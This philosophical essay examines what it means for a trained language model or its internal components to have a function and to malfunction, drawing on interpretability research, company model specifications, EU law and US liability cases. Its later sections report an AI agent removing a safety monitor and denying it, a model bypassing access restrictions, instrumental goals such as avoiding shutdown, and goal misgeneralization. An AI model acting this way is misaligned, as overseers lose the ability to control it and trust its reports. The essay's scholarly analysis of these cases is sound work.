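A theory that bases functions on history must account for things that are alike but have different pasts. Millikan accepts that the heart of a person's chance double would have no function. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss the same problem for models, using a case they call "Swamp LLM", after the philosophers' example of a man whom lightning forms by accident in a swamp. In their case, the random weights that a new model starts with happen to be exactly those of a fully trained one.

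With the same settings, the two models would produce the same answers and show the same patterns of internal activity. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless hold that the untrained model's states have no functions and represent nothing. No process selected those states, so there is no principled way to say which of the model's outputs are successes and which are failures.

Ordinary copies of a trained model don't raise this problem. When a company copies the weights to a second computer, the copy exists because of the original's training, so a selection theorist can say that it inherits the original's functions. Swamp LLM has no such connection to any training. It would also be so improbable that nobody needs a policy for it, and a theorist can say, as Millikan does about the double, that she is explaining the functions of things that actually exist.

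In their second case, "Lucky Pre-Training", the duplicate has some training history. One model is pretrained and then fine-tuned, while another is only pretrained but happens to end up with the same weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the second model has only the functions that pretraining can give. If both models tell a user that cracking her knuckles causes arthritis, the first has failed to be truthful, but the second may have produced a perfectly good continuation of the text.

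They add that even brief fine-tuning could quickly give Swamp LLM functions. But if it already gave the answers that raters prefer, fine-tuning would hardly change its weights. It would gain a standard it had lacked while staying almost exactly the same. That is not absurd, since Dennett's vending machine also came under a new standard without any change to its parts, but that happened because people had begun to rely on the machine for something new.

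If a company found the untrained duplicate, tested it and sold it as a health adviser, people could rely on it too. A customer who got the arthritis answer would have the same complaint as a customer of the trained model, and the company could hardly defend itself by proving that its model had never been trained. Training may explain why the trained model gives that answer and provide a standard by which the answer is wrong, but the complaint about the duplicate has to rest on something else.

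## Can human purposes give functions to parts that nobody designed?

A customer of the untrained duplicate can complain because the company sold it as a health adviser. Human purposes can therefore set a standard for a whole model, regardless of its training. It is less clear whether they can set one for its parts. The company cares how the chatbot answers but usually has no wishes about the patterns of activity that produce the answers. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", so researchers typically don't know how a model performs a task.

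Suppose a pattern appears inside a health chatbot when the patient is a child, and leads it to recommend smaller doses of medicine. Nobody put the pattern there. A mother asks about her "4yo", the pattern doesn't appear, and the chatbot recommends an adult dose. The answer is clearly bad, but the pattern has malfunctioned only if it was supposed to appear.

### An argument from missing beliefs

The philosopher Clint Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque neural networks don't get functions from anyone's intentions. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, his reason is that engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. The designer of a blow-dryer can intend the coil to heat the air because she knows the coil is there and what it does. Engineers who have never noticed the child pattern can't intend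 it to do anything. The ICE theory has the same implication, since under it a person can ascribe a function to something only if she has a justified belief that it can perform that function.

This argument doesn't affect theories of function that don't require such beliefs. The child pattern could still have a causal-role function, because it helps explain how the model chooses doses. It could also have a selected-effect function, if training strengthened it because it led to good answers. Someone who accepts Hurshman's argument can still say that components have functions, but can't trace those functions to human intentions.

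If a part's function depended on beliefs about that part, the function could begin at an odd time. If a researcher discovered the child pattern on a Tuesday and the company decided to keep it, the pattern's failure on Wednesday would be a malfunction, but an identical failure on Monday would not. A defender of the ICE theory could say that people can't ascribe a function to something before they know about it. But a researcher reading Monday's conversations would want to say that the pattern had already gone wrong.

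### Roman concrete

*Doing without etiological functions* replies that people can give a component a function without knowing that the component exists. An AI system as a whole has a *deployment function* to do X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if engineers trained it only to predict the next token. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F. The child pattern helps the chatbot give good health advice by signalling that the patient is a child, so its function is to signal that.

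The paper's example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the plates helped it do so. The paper concludes that the minerals' function was to form the plates. The minerals came from reactions between water and rock, so the builders did not design them, just as engineers do not design the patterns in a network.

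A critic could agree that the minerals explain the concrete's durability and still deny that this is their function. In Larry Wright's example, a loose nut adjusts a valve and so keeps an engine running well, which is also something people want. By the paper's rule, adjusting the valve seems to be the nut's function, and the nut malfunctions if it slips out. We can't exclude the nut just because nobody designed it to be there, since nobody designed the mineral plates either.

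The rule might instead require the contribution to be regular. The plates form repeatedly in concrete of this kind, but the nut landed under the screw only once. This requirement is hard to apply to trained models, because a useful pattern might arise by luck in a single training run, after which the company copies it to thousands of computers.

### When does a component malfunction?

Under Cummins's theory, a slow laptop fan falls short only if the laptop was supposed to stay cool, and the theory doesn't establish that it was. Deployment functions supply this standard because they start from what people want the whole system to do. *Doing without etiological functions* concludes that a component malfunctions if it fails to make its "characteristic contribution" to what people want from the system. The paper explains misrepresentation in the same way, so a component misrepresents something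 if its function is to carry information about that thing and it fails to do so. For example, when the mother asks about her son and the child pattern stays inactive, the pattern misrepresents the patient.

The word "characteristic" matters because the pattern contributes nothing on this occasion. It has a function only because it usually signals children.

Suppose training had produced no pattern that distinguished children from adults. The model would often recommend the wrong dose, but none of its parts would be a failed child detector. A laptop fan that leaves the factory broken is still supposed to move air because a designer gave it that job, but nobody assigns jobs to the individual parts of a network. The paper's rule therefore implies that a model can fail even when none of its components is malfunctioning. This seems right, since an engineer who wanted better doses would have to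 add an ability rather than repair one.

A system can also fail without a broken part when someone uses it for something it cannot do. By definition, anyone who uses a system can give it a deployment function, so a gambler who asks a chatbot for next week's lottery numbers gives it the function of predicting them. The chatbot fails, just as Artiga's tea bag fails to carry anyone to the moon. But none of its components helps to predict lottery numbers, so none malfunctions when the prediction is wrong. Whole systems therefore acquire deployment functions more easily than their parts do.

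### How researchers decide what a part does

People who study the insides of models want to predict failures, reduce bad behavior and build models that serve people better. The paper's main argument against relying on training history is that these researchers therefore care about how components contribute to the tasks people use a model for now, and that the roles established in training may be different.

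Interpretability researchers' methods support part of this argument. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that researchers can describe a component's functional role by what activates it, what happens afterwards, or preferably both. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) sets out a procedure in which an AI agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis about its role, tests the hypothesis and chooses a label from a fixed list. After labelling all the components, the agent describes the task the model is performing.

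None of these steps involves finding out what happened in training or what people deploy the model for. The agent works out the task from the model's activity and behavior, which is closer to Cummins's kind of analysis. Human purposes matter when someone decides which behavior is worth studying or needs correcting.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two common tests. To find out whether the child pattern is necessary for smaller doses, researchers would remove it and see whether the model recommended adult doses for children. To find out whether it is sufficient, they would copy the pattern's activity from a question that mentions a child into one that doesn't, and see whether the model recommended a smaller dose.

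Such tests matter because a model can contain information that it doesn't use. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which the slightly different colors of neurons happen to mirror something in the world. Nothing in the brain responds to those colors, so they don't represent anything. Similarly, researchers might be able to read a patient's age from activity that no later component uses. That activity would have no deployment function, because it contributes nothing to the answer.

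Removing a component can mislead researchers about what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) compares such experiments with research on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region impairs a finch's singing at once, but a finch recovers its song after the region is permanently destroyed. The sudden change disrupts other circuits, so the region looks more necessary than it is. In language models, a component can instead look less important than it is, because later components sometimes partly compensate for its removal. The child pattern might normally set the dose even if removing it changes the dose very little.

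*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) holds that assessing whether a network fulfils its function requires breaking it down into components. This seems to be the wrong order for deployment functions, because a pharmacist can tell that a chatbot recommended too much medicine without examining the chatbot's components. Researchers need to identify those components only to explain the mistake.

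### One model with two jobs

Suppose a company deploys the same model as a health adviser and as a writing tool for novelists. The model then has two deployment functions. Suppose one of its components tracks what most people believe. This component helps the writing tool make a character such as a superstitious grandmother convincing. It also often helps the health adviser give accurate answers, because popular beliefs about health are often true.

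A writing tool and a health adviser might run the same model, with a component that makes it more likely to mention arthritis when someone mentions knuckle-cracking. In the writing tool, the component has performed its function when it does this. In the health adviser, we could say that its function is to carry information about joints, in which case the same calculation has misrepresented them.

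Dennett's vending machine also came to be judged by different standards though nothing inside it had changed. It is more surprising that the content of a model's inner state could change this way, since what the state was about would then depend on which service the company was selling. But an engineer who wants to correct the component already has to know which service she is trying to improve.

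A harder problem arises within the health adviser alone. If the component contributes to accurate answers by tracking popular beliefs, it worked properly when the chatbot was asked about knuckles, but if it does so by tracking the facts about joints, it failed. Truth and approval in fine-tuning raise the same kind of ambiguity, and replacing training history with present use doesn't remove it. The company wants accuracy, so the arthritis answer is a failure of the chatbot, but that doesn't settle whether this component malfunctioned.

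### Parts that help one use and harm another

Some components may be useful in one service and harmful in another. For example, a component might detect what a user hopes to hear and steer the answer towards it. People who use a chatbot for company may want this, but in the health adviser it makes the model confirm users' myths.

In the health adviser, the agreeable component contributes nothing to accuracy, so by the paper's rule it has no function there and can't malfunction. It could be the main cause of the adviser's false answers without being defective. Engineers who found it could still remove it because of the damage it does, just as a mechanic would take a stone out of a gearbox without calling the stone broken.

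If both services run on a single shared model, however, removing the component would improve one and spoil the other. The definition of a deployment function doesn't rank the two uses, and it includes bad uses too. If a swindler uses the model to flatter people out of their savings, the component has a function in his scheme, and a safeguard that makes the model refuse to help him interferes with that function. As with Franssen's good thumbscrew, saying that a component performs its function doesn't imply approval of that function.

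### Before anyone has used the model

Suppose a company has put a new model online, but nobody has downloaded it yet. The model can already have a deployment function, because the definition also counts what people design a system to do. If the engineers designed the model to give health advice, it already has that function, just as a new vending machine in a warehouse is already for selling drinks. For the child pattern to have a function too, "contributes" must include what the pattern would contribute once someone used the model.

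A general-purpose model is a harder case because its makers may intend only that people find it useful. That purpose is too vague to determine whether the component that responds to knuckle-cracking is supposed to track popular beliefs or the facts. On the deployment account, there may be no answer until somebody uses the model for something more specific.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that a representation's function depends partly on the later parts of the system that use it. In the unused model, later components already respond to the child pattern by lowering the dose. This is some reason to say that the pattern is about children even before anyone downloads the model. But we can't say that children ought to get a lower dose without knowing what the model is for.

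### How a selected-effect theorist could answer

*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* says that selected-effect theories apply only imperfectly to artificial systems, because engineers do the selecting. But people also do the selecting when they breed plants and animals.

Selected-effect theories can also explain the Roman concrete example. The builders presumably kept using their recipe because earlier structures had lasted in the sea. If so, the minerals' effect helps explain why people made more of this concrete, which gives the minerals a selected-effect function even if nobody knew about them. The example is therefore a good reply to Hurshman but gives little reason to prefer deployment functions to selected effects. Only the first batch could distinguish the two theories, because it had no successful predecessors.

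The argument about researchers' interests is also weaker than it looks. Someone trying to predict a chatbot's failures has good reason to study its training. If raters saw many questions about adults and almost none about children, the child pattern is more likely to be unreliable. A supporter of deployment functions can accept this, because training history can help predict where a model will fail without determining what counts as failure.

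Selected-effect theorists can add that functions are more stable on their account. What a pattern represents wouldn't change when a customer finds a new use for the model, so a researcher's findings about one copy would hold for all copies.

This stability is a disadvantage when people's purposes change. Suppose a veterinary clinic starts using the health adviser, and the child pattern appears when someone asks about a puppy, so the model recommends a smaller dose. If training selected the pattern for detecting human children, its appearance here is a mistake, even though it produces the answer the clinic needs. A selected-effect theorist could call this an accidental use, like that of the plate under the flowerpot. If engineers then trained the model on vets' ratings, the pattern could also acquire the selected-effect function of detecting young animals. But the clinic may never retrain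 the model, and the two theories would then assign the pattern different functions for as long as the clinic used it.

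## Whose purposes do company documents and the law go by?

Philosophers can leave open whether the health adviser malfunctions when its child pattern responds to a puppy, but an engineer deciding whether to retrain the model needs an answer, as does a judge deciding whether the company must pay for a patient's injuries. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how they want their models to behave, and lawmakers have written rules about what an AI system is for and when a product is defective. These documents and rules provide working answers, and they differ in how they rank the purposes of makers and users.

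### OpenAI's order of authority

OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and published the current version on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Developers here are businesses that build services on the model, such as the company with the health chatbot.

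When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules from defaults. Developers and users cannot override hard rules, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb. Defaults apply unless someone asks for something else, so if a user asks the model to insult her for fun, it generally should. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that the October revision left this order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

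Truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. The model can give the novelist a superstition about knuckles if she asks for one, but it shouldn't start agreeing with the worried woman just because she seems to hope it will. If the developer of the health chatbot has told the model to give only accurate medical information, that instruction takes priority over the novelist's request, because the developer outranks her.

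OpenAI thus sets limits on what anyone may do with the model but leaves others to decide much of what it is for. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) called the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". The company also separates the model's purpose from its own, which is to benefit humanity, and doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It promises to train for the user's benefit and not for revenue. By that standard, a chatbot that flatters people into coming back has failed, even if it makes its maker a lot of money.

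### Anthropic's looser ranking

*Claude's Constitution* describes Anthropic's "intentions for Claude's values and behavior", and the company treats it as the final authority on its vision for the model. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from operators (businesses that build services on Claude), and from users. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic ranks them by trust in roughly that order, from most to least, but says that the order is not strict. An operator can, for example, restrict Claude to questions about joints, but can't turn it against users' basic interests.

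The January version tells Claude to refuse if Anthropic asks for something seriously unethical, but not to resist when Anthropic legitimately tries to pause or stop it. A maker can therefore intend its product to resist some of the maker's own wishes. Intentionalists can accept this, just as they can accept that a lock works properly when it keeps out the locksmith who made it.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The difference affects what counts as a failure, because an answer can show poor character without breaking any rule. Checking an answer against a rule about when to refuse is fairly easy, but people will disagree more often about whether an answer shows poor character.

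### When the model and the document disagree

OpenAI says it publishes the Spec partly so that users who see the model do something odd can check whether the company intended it. If training has taught a model something contrary to the Spec, OpenAI treats the mismatch as a serious bug and changes either the model or the Spec. If a can opener had a soft blade, Hilpinen would similarly ask whether the workshop departed from the drawings or the drawings were wrong. But if engineers can fix a fault by rewriting the document, they must be judging the document by some further purpose.

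Other mismatches are less like bugs. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behavior it expects within the next three months, so a model can fall short of a rule OpenAI hasn't yet trained it to follow. Training also can't cover every situation. And a model may give the right answers in training for reasons its engineers didn't intend, then behave differently elsewhere, as a chatbot would if it had learned to please raters rather than tell the truth.

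*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. It seems fairer to judge a model by what its maker was aiming for when training it than by the new Spec, which, applied strictly, would make every model the company sells slightly defective. Similarly, a fan does not become defective when its maker announces a quieter one for next year.

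The October version also changed how OpenAI classifies what can go wrong. According to Mowshowitz, the old list separated misaligned goals from execution errors, while the new one replaces both with "failures originating with GPT" (GPT is the Spec's new name for the model). He would keep the distinction, and he seems right, because the two need different repairs. GPT-3's 14812 was an execution error. Constantin mentions a more worrying case, in which an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

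Anthropic likewise describes failures as places where Claude's behavior "comes apart from our intentions". It wrote Claude's constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialized models don't fully fit the document. The same answer could therefore be a failure in one Claude model and acceptable in another.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell how often a model fails by these standards. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that a behavior described in a spec may have no matching test. For instance, OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.3 Codex discusses how the model avoids destroying data but does not clearly evaluate whether it pauses for approval when it should. It can also be unclear whether a single incident is isolated or a sign of a wider problem.

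### Could a model outgrow its document?

Newer models already don't need some of the advice in the Spec. OpenAI used to tell models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learn to do this in training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August the company removed outdated guidance written for models that came before its reasoning models. The standard in such cases stays the same, since the answer should still be right.

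A model could also come to know better than the people who wrote the document, but OpenAI doesn't want it to act on that knowledge on its own initiative. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". GPT can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has made. The same goes for instructions from OpenAI, including the Spec itself. So a model that correctly predicted next year's Spec and followed it now would be failing by the current Spec.

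Anthropic also expects to revise its document over time, as Mowshowitz notes in *Claude's Constitutional Structure*. In the January version, the company hopes that if Claude comes to see further than people do, it will use legitimate argument to help them see further too. Anthropic thus allows that the model might be right and the document wrong, but the company still decides whether the document changes.

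### What a system is for under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 judges a system's purpose by what the company tells other people. If the law went by the company's private intentions, the company could escape blame by intending the system to do very little. The Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use that its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as specified in the instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name.

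This gives priority to makers, but their purpose has to be public, as in Houkes and Vermaas's theory of use plans. A company that advertises a chatbot for health advice has given it that purpose, even if the company's engineers privately doubt that the chatbot can advise people well.

Users' habits matter under the definition of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or for sorting emergency patients, must assess the risks of such misuse. If Dennett's stepladder came under these rules, standing on its paint shelf would remain misuse even if nearly everyone did it, but the designer would have to plan for it.

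Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A hospital would do so if it set up a general-purpose chatbot to decide which emergency patients doctors see first. The original provider would no longer be the provider of that particular system, but it would still have to cooperate with the new one unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. A warning like the one on Dennett's ladder therefore has some legal force. Under the Act, a new use shifts responsibility only where lawmakers think the stakes are high enough. The veterinary clinic takes on no such duties, because advising on puppies is not on the high-risk list.

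General-purpose models fit this scheme awkwardly because the Act defines them by the wide range of tasks they can perform. Their makers have separate duties, such as giving technical information to businesses that build on the model. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) explains that companies that sign the code commit to describing how they intend a model to behave, including how it should prioritise a user's instructions against the system prompt, which contains standing instructions for the model. The EU therefore asks the maker of a model with no single purpose for something like OpenAI's chain of command.

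The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their makers a year later. The Act originally scheduled the rules on systems such as those used for emergency triage for August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules, to December 2027 at the latest.

### Is a worse system still the same system?

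A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", so officials have to judge when an updated system is still the one they approved. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, offers a test based on a theory by Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas, who hold that an artifact's identity depends on its function together with the setting it is designed for. Ferrario's test has three parts:

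- the *techno-function*, which is what the system is designed to do;
- the *trustworthiness profile*, which lists the requirements it must meet to function appropriately in its setting, such as accuracy and fairness;
- the *trustworthiness level*, which measures how well it meets them at a given time.

A system persists from one time to another only if all three stay the same.

Ferrario imagines a hospital system that gives emergency patients low or high priority. A respiratory disease then spreads among older people, so the patients no longer resemble those in the training data. The provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds rules to reduce unfairness between age groups, and changes how the system explains its decisions. The provider insists it is the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians want a full new assessment. Unless the provider had planned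 for these changes in its documentation, the clinicians are right by Ferrario's test, because the requirements are no longer the same.

The test also applies when one model serves as both a health adviser and a writing tool. The weights are identical, but the two services have different functions and requirements, so they are two systems, each with its own standard.

The test does not handle decline well. Suppose nobody touches the triage system, but its accuracy falls because the patients have changed. Its trustworthiness level has dropped, so strictly speaking, the test implies that the original system no longer exists. The hospital would rather say that the system it bought has become defective. Korsgaard had a similar problem with houses so bad that they stop being houses. Ferrario can allow for drops that the documentation anticipated, and *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial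 Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) requires only "compatible" levels. This covers small declines, but large declines are when people most need to be able to say that the same system got worse.

Ferrario's 2025 paper also uses trustworthiness to sort AI systems into kinds. Carrara and Vermaas had distinguished kinds of artifact partly by their operational principle, meaning the way the parts work together to perform the function. Ferrario replaces the operational principle with trustworthiness. This suits trained models because nobody has to understand what happens inside them to classify them, and a system can remain in its kind after retraining.

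But two health chatbots could meet the same requirements and get the same scores while working differently, one tracking the facts about joints and the other tracking what its raters believed. Under Ferrario's criteria, they would count as the same, yet they would give different answers wherever the raters were wrong and the tests didn't cover the question. An engineer trying to prevent future mistakes would want to classify them separately.

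### The safety people are entitled to expect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers claims by people whom a product has already injured. It includes software and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Under the new directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The preamble explains that "a person" here means the public at large, not any particular individual. Courts must consider how the company presents the product, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is intended for, but neither the maker's intentions nor one user's purpose determines whether it is defective.

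The test concerns safety, so it doesn't match the philosophers' idea of malfunction. If a chatbot repeats the knuckle myth to a healthy woman, it has failed to give an accurate answer, but she has no claim if she comes to no harm. A chatbot that recommends an adult dose for a four-year-old is much more likely to be defective in law. Vaesen's X-ray hair remover would also be defective, although it removed hair as promised.

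Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after it reaches the market. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. So a company can't excuse a dangerous answer just by saying that the model picked it up in training and no engineer wanted it. Courts normally judge a product as it was when it went on the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control of it, for example through updates, they judge it as it was when that control ended. A company that retrains its health adviser every month could therefore make it defective years after launch.

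The word "entitled" is difficult to apply. If people get used to chatbots that invent facts, the company may argue that nobody is entitled to expect better. A judge can reply that people may be entitled to more than they have come to expect. She then needs another basis for deciding what they are entitled to, and the product's purpose seems the obvious one. For example, people can reasonably demand more caution about drug doses from a health adviser than from a writing tool, even if both run the same model.

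### Two American tests and two lawsuits

In American law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a ballpoint pen that leaves the factory without its ball. This rarely helps people who sue over a trained model, because every copy has the same weights. They usually have to argue that the design is defective, and states use two main tests. Under the *consumer-expectations* test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or foreseeable way. Under the *risk-utility* test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, which courts often judge by comparing it with a reasonable alternative. California lets claimants use either test, but allows the first only for products whose safety ordinary people can judge from experience.

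The consumer-expectations test judges a product by what its users expect, while the risk-utility test compares it with what its makers could have built instead. For a chatbot, the alternative might be the same chatbot with more fine-tuning, an age check or a filter on its answers. A company can defend itself under the second test by showing that every available change would have made the chatbot much less useful.

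*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters. His mother sued the company and Google, among others. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) recounts that the court treated the chatbot as a product, and that the judge was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

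In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also killed himself, sued OpenAI in California. They argue that ChatGPT's design fails both tests. OpenAI denied responsibility that November and blamed misuse, pointing out among other things that its terms forbid anyone under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent. OpenAI was appealing to what Vermaas and Houkes call proper use. But both tests take account of foreseeable use, and it is easy to foresee that teenagers will use a popular chatbot without asking their parents. The parents also criticise the Model Spec's instructions for conversations about suicide. If a court accepted that criticism, a model could be defective because it followed its maker's document exactly.

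It is often hard to prove which design choice led to a harmful answer in a model with billions of adjustable numbers. Hilbert recommends presuming a defect when a system causes a foreseeable type of harm, so that the company has to show it took enough care. The EU directive already has a version of this rule, which lets a court presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

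### Layers of human intention

Hilbert thinks the American cases share the principle that responsibility follows the human intentions that shaped the system. Engineers must choose an objective before training can start. More intentions enter later, as developers select data and feedback, deployers choose an audience and safeguards, users write prompts, and people respond or fail to respond once harm appears. If a health chatbot gives someone dangerous misinformation, Hilbert traces it to the developer, whose choices left the model prone to invent answers when it should decline, and to the deployer, who used such a model for something so risky.

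Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Someone who makes an ordinary die chooses the probabilities but not how each throw lands. Similarly, a developer chooses the process that makes some words likelier than others, but not the words a particular user reads. Responsibility then depends on how specific each party's intention was and on what that party knew or should have known. Hilbert says the chain of intention would break only if a system could replace its objective with one no longer derived from any human's.

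This is a plausible account of who should pay, but it is less helpful for working out what the model was supposed to do. The developer may want accuracy, the deployer may want customers to return, and the user may want to hear that she is right about her knuckles. A court can make one company pay 60% of the damages and another 40%, but we can't learn from that split which answer would have been right.

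Choosing an objective is also different from intending what it rewards. Hilbert calls what the objective encodes a "goal" and the human act of choosing it an "intention", and he holds that somebody's intention is behind every goal. The engineer who typed a minus sign in the wrong place is a counterexample, because her program rewards the answers that raters rejected, and nobody chose that goal. Hilbert can still hold her responsible because she should have checked her work, but then she is responsible through carelessness rather than intention. He also quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to deny intending the means you take to your end. But rewarding the rejected answers was not a means to anything the engineer wanted. Training gave her chatbot a consistent tendency to repeat the myth, which served nobody's purpose.

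## Can training give a model a standard of its own?

Nobody wants the chatbot with the misplaced minus sign, but it repeats the knuckle myth very reliably. To call it sound anyway, we would need a standard that belongs to the chatbot rather than to its makers or users.

Living things seem to have standards of their own. A bulldog may have the flat face that its breeder wanted and its owner loves, and still be unhealthy because it struggles to breathe. A thistle can thrive in a lawn even though the gardener wants it dead. If a model had a standard of its own, it could likewise be defective even if its makers and users were satisfied, or sound even if they were disappointed.

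The history of rewards in training comes close to giving a model a standard of its own, because what was rewarded can differ from what anyone wanted. But a standard is the model's own only if something about the model makes it the right one to apply. A hammer can fail the standard of weighing less than a feather, for example, without being defective.

### Planting a bed

Aristotle gave the classic account of how trees differ from beds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that natural things have their origin in themselves, while crafted things have theirs in the craftsperson, who has the thing's form in mind. In the *Physics*, he adds that natural things contain a source of their own change. An acorn grows into an oak without anyone arranging the branches, but wood has no tendency to become a bed. He borrows an example from Antiphon, who pointed out that if you buried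 a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, you would get a tree, not another bed.

This suggests why an oak's standard seems to be its own. When frost kills a seedling, it interrupts something the seedling was doing, whereas a collapsing bed interrupts only the sleep of the person on it.

A trained model fits neither description neatly. No engineer specified GPT-3's mechanism, so nobody had its inner form in mind, and in this respect it is more like an oak than a bed. But the source of its changes was outside it. Its parameters stopped changing when the engineers stopped the training program, whereas a seedling goes on growing for a while even in a dark cupboard.

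*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) classes AI systems as artifacts, like beds. People impose a system's ends on it through design, training and deployment, and Fourie thinks this leaves it with a weaker unity than an animal has. People can easily give an artifact a new purpose, whereas a horse's form prevents it from becoming a cow. AI systems also have layers. Chips are the material for a computer, the computer for a trained model, and the model for a service such as a health chatbot. People can impose a different end at each layer, and these ends may conflict.

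### Means that nobody wanted

Fourie's main subject is instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, which help with many different ends. Many researchers regard them as one of the main dangers of advanced AI. Fourie explains them with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams. Similarly, if engineers reward a system for planning far ahead and then use it where computing power is scarce, getting more computing power may become necessary for the end they imposed. Fourie writes that this "is not a malfunction," although nobody told the system to get more computing power.

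Fourie thinks other unwanted behavior comes from coincidence, as when a man goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Developers can't foresee every such coincidence. He therefore recommends managing instrumental goals, for instance by limiting how far ahead systems plan, instead of trying to remove them as if they were bugs.

A system can do unwanted things without any part of it being broken, but having no broken parts doesn't make the system sound. Fourie says that an artifact can malfunction relative to people's intentions while still operating according to its actual structure. But everything operates according to its actual structure, including a fan with a burnt-out motor, so this can't be a standard for telling sound artifacts from defective ones. A means also isn't excused because the end required it. The Tricho System was defective precisely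 because it could not remove hair without X-rays.

Many unwanted means aren't necessary to the end. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Presumably Claude could have reported that it couldn't get the data. The workaround was convenient rather than necessary, so hypothetical necessity doesn't explain why Claude took it.

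### The agent that ran past the coin

On Fourie's account, people impose all of a system's ends. An experiment from 2022 seems to show a system acquiring an end that nobody gave it. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and has to get past pits and enemies to reach a coin worth ten points. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still skilfully avoided the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. When it did collect the coin, it was often because the coin was in its way.

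We could call the agent incompetent if it had fallen into the pits, but it used its skills to reach a place that nobody cared about. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues found something similar in a game where the agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent collected more than it could use, as if collecting keys had become a goal in itself.

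The CoinRun agent may have failed, or it may have succeeded at something else. We can't tell from its training scores what it had learned to do, because an agent heading for the coin and an agent heading for the right-hand wall would both have earned ten points on every level they finished. We can distinguish them only if the coin is sometimes elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in some of the training levels, the agents trained on them ran past it less often.

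Saying that the agent "wants" to reach the end of the level helps us predict what it will do, but doesn't show that the agent has a standard of its own. We can also predict a river's course by imagining that it wants to reach the sea, and a dammed river hasn't failed at anything. Suppose that on one level the agent bumps into an enemy, turns back and happens to collect the coin without reaching the end. The researchers would be pleased. If reaching the end were the agent's own standard, it would have failed, but it is hard to see what would have gone wrong for the agent.

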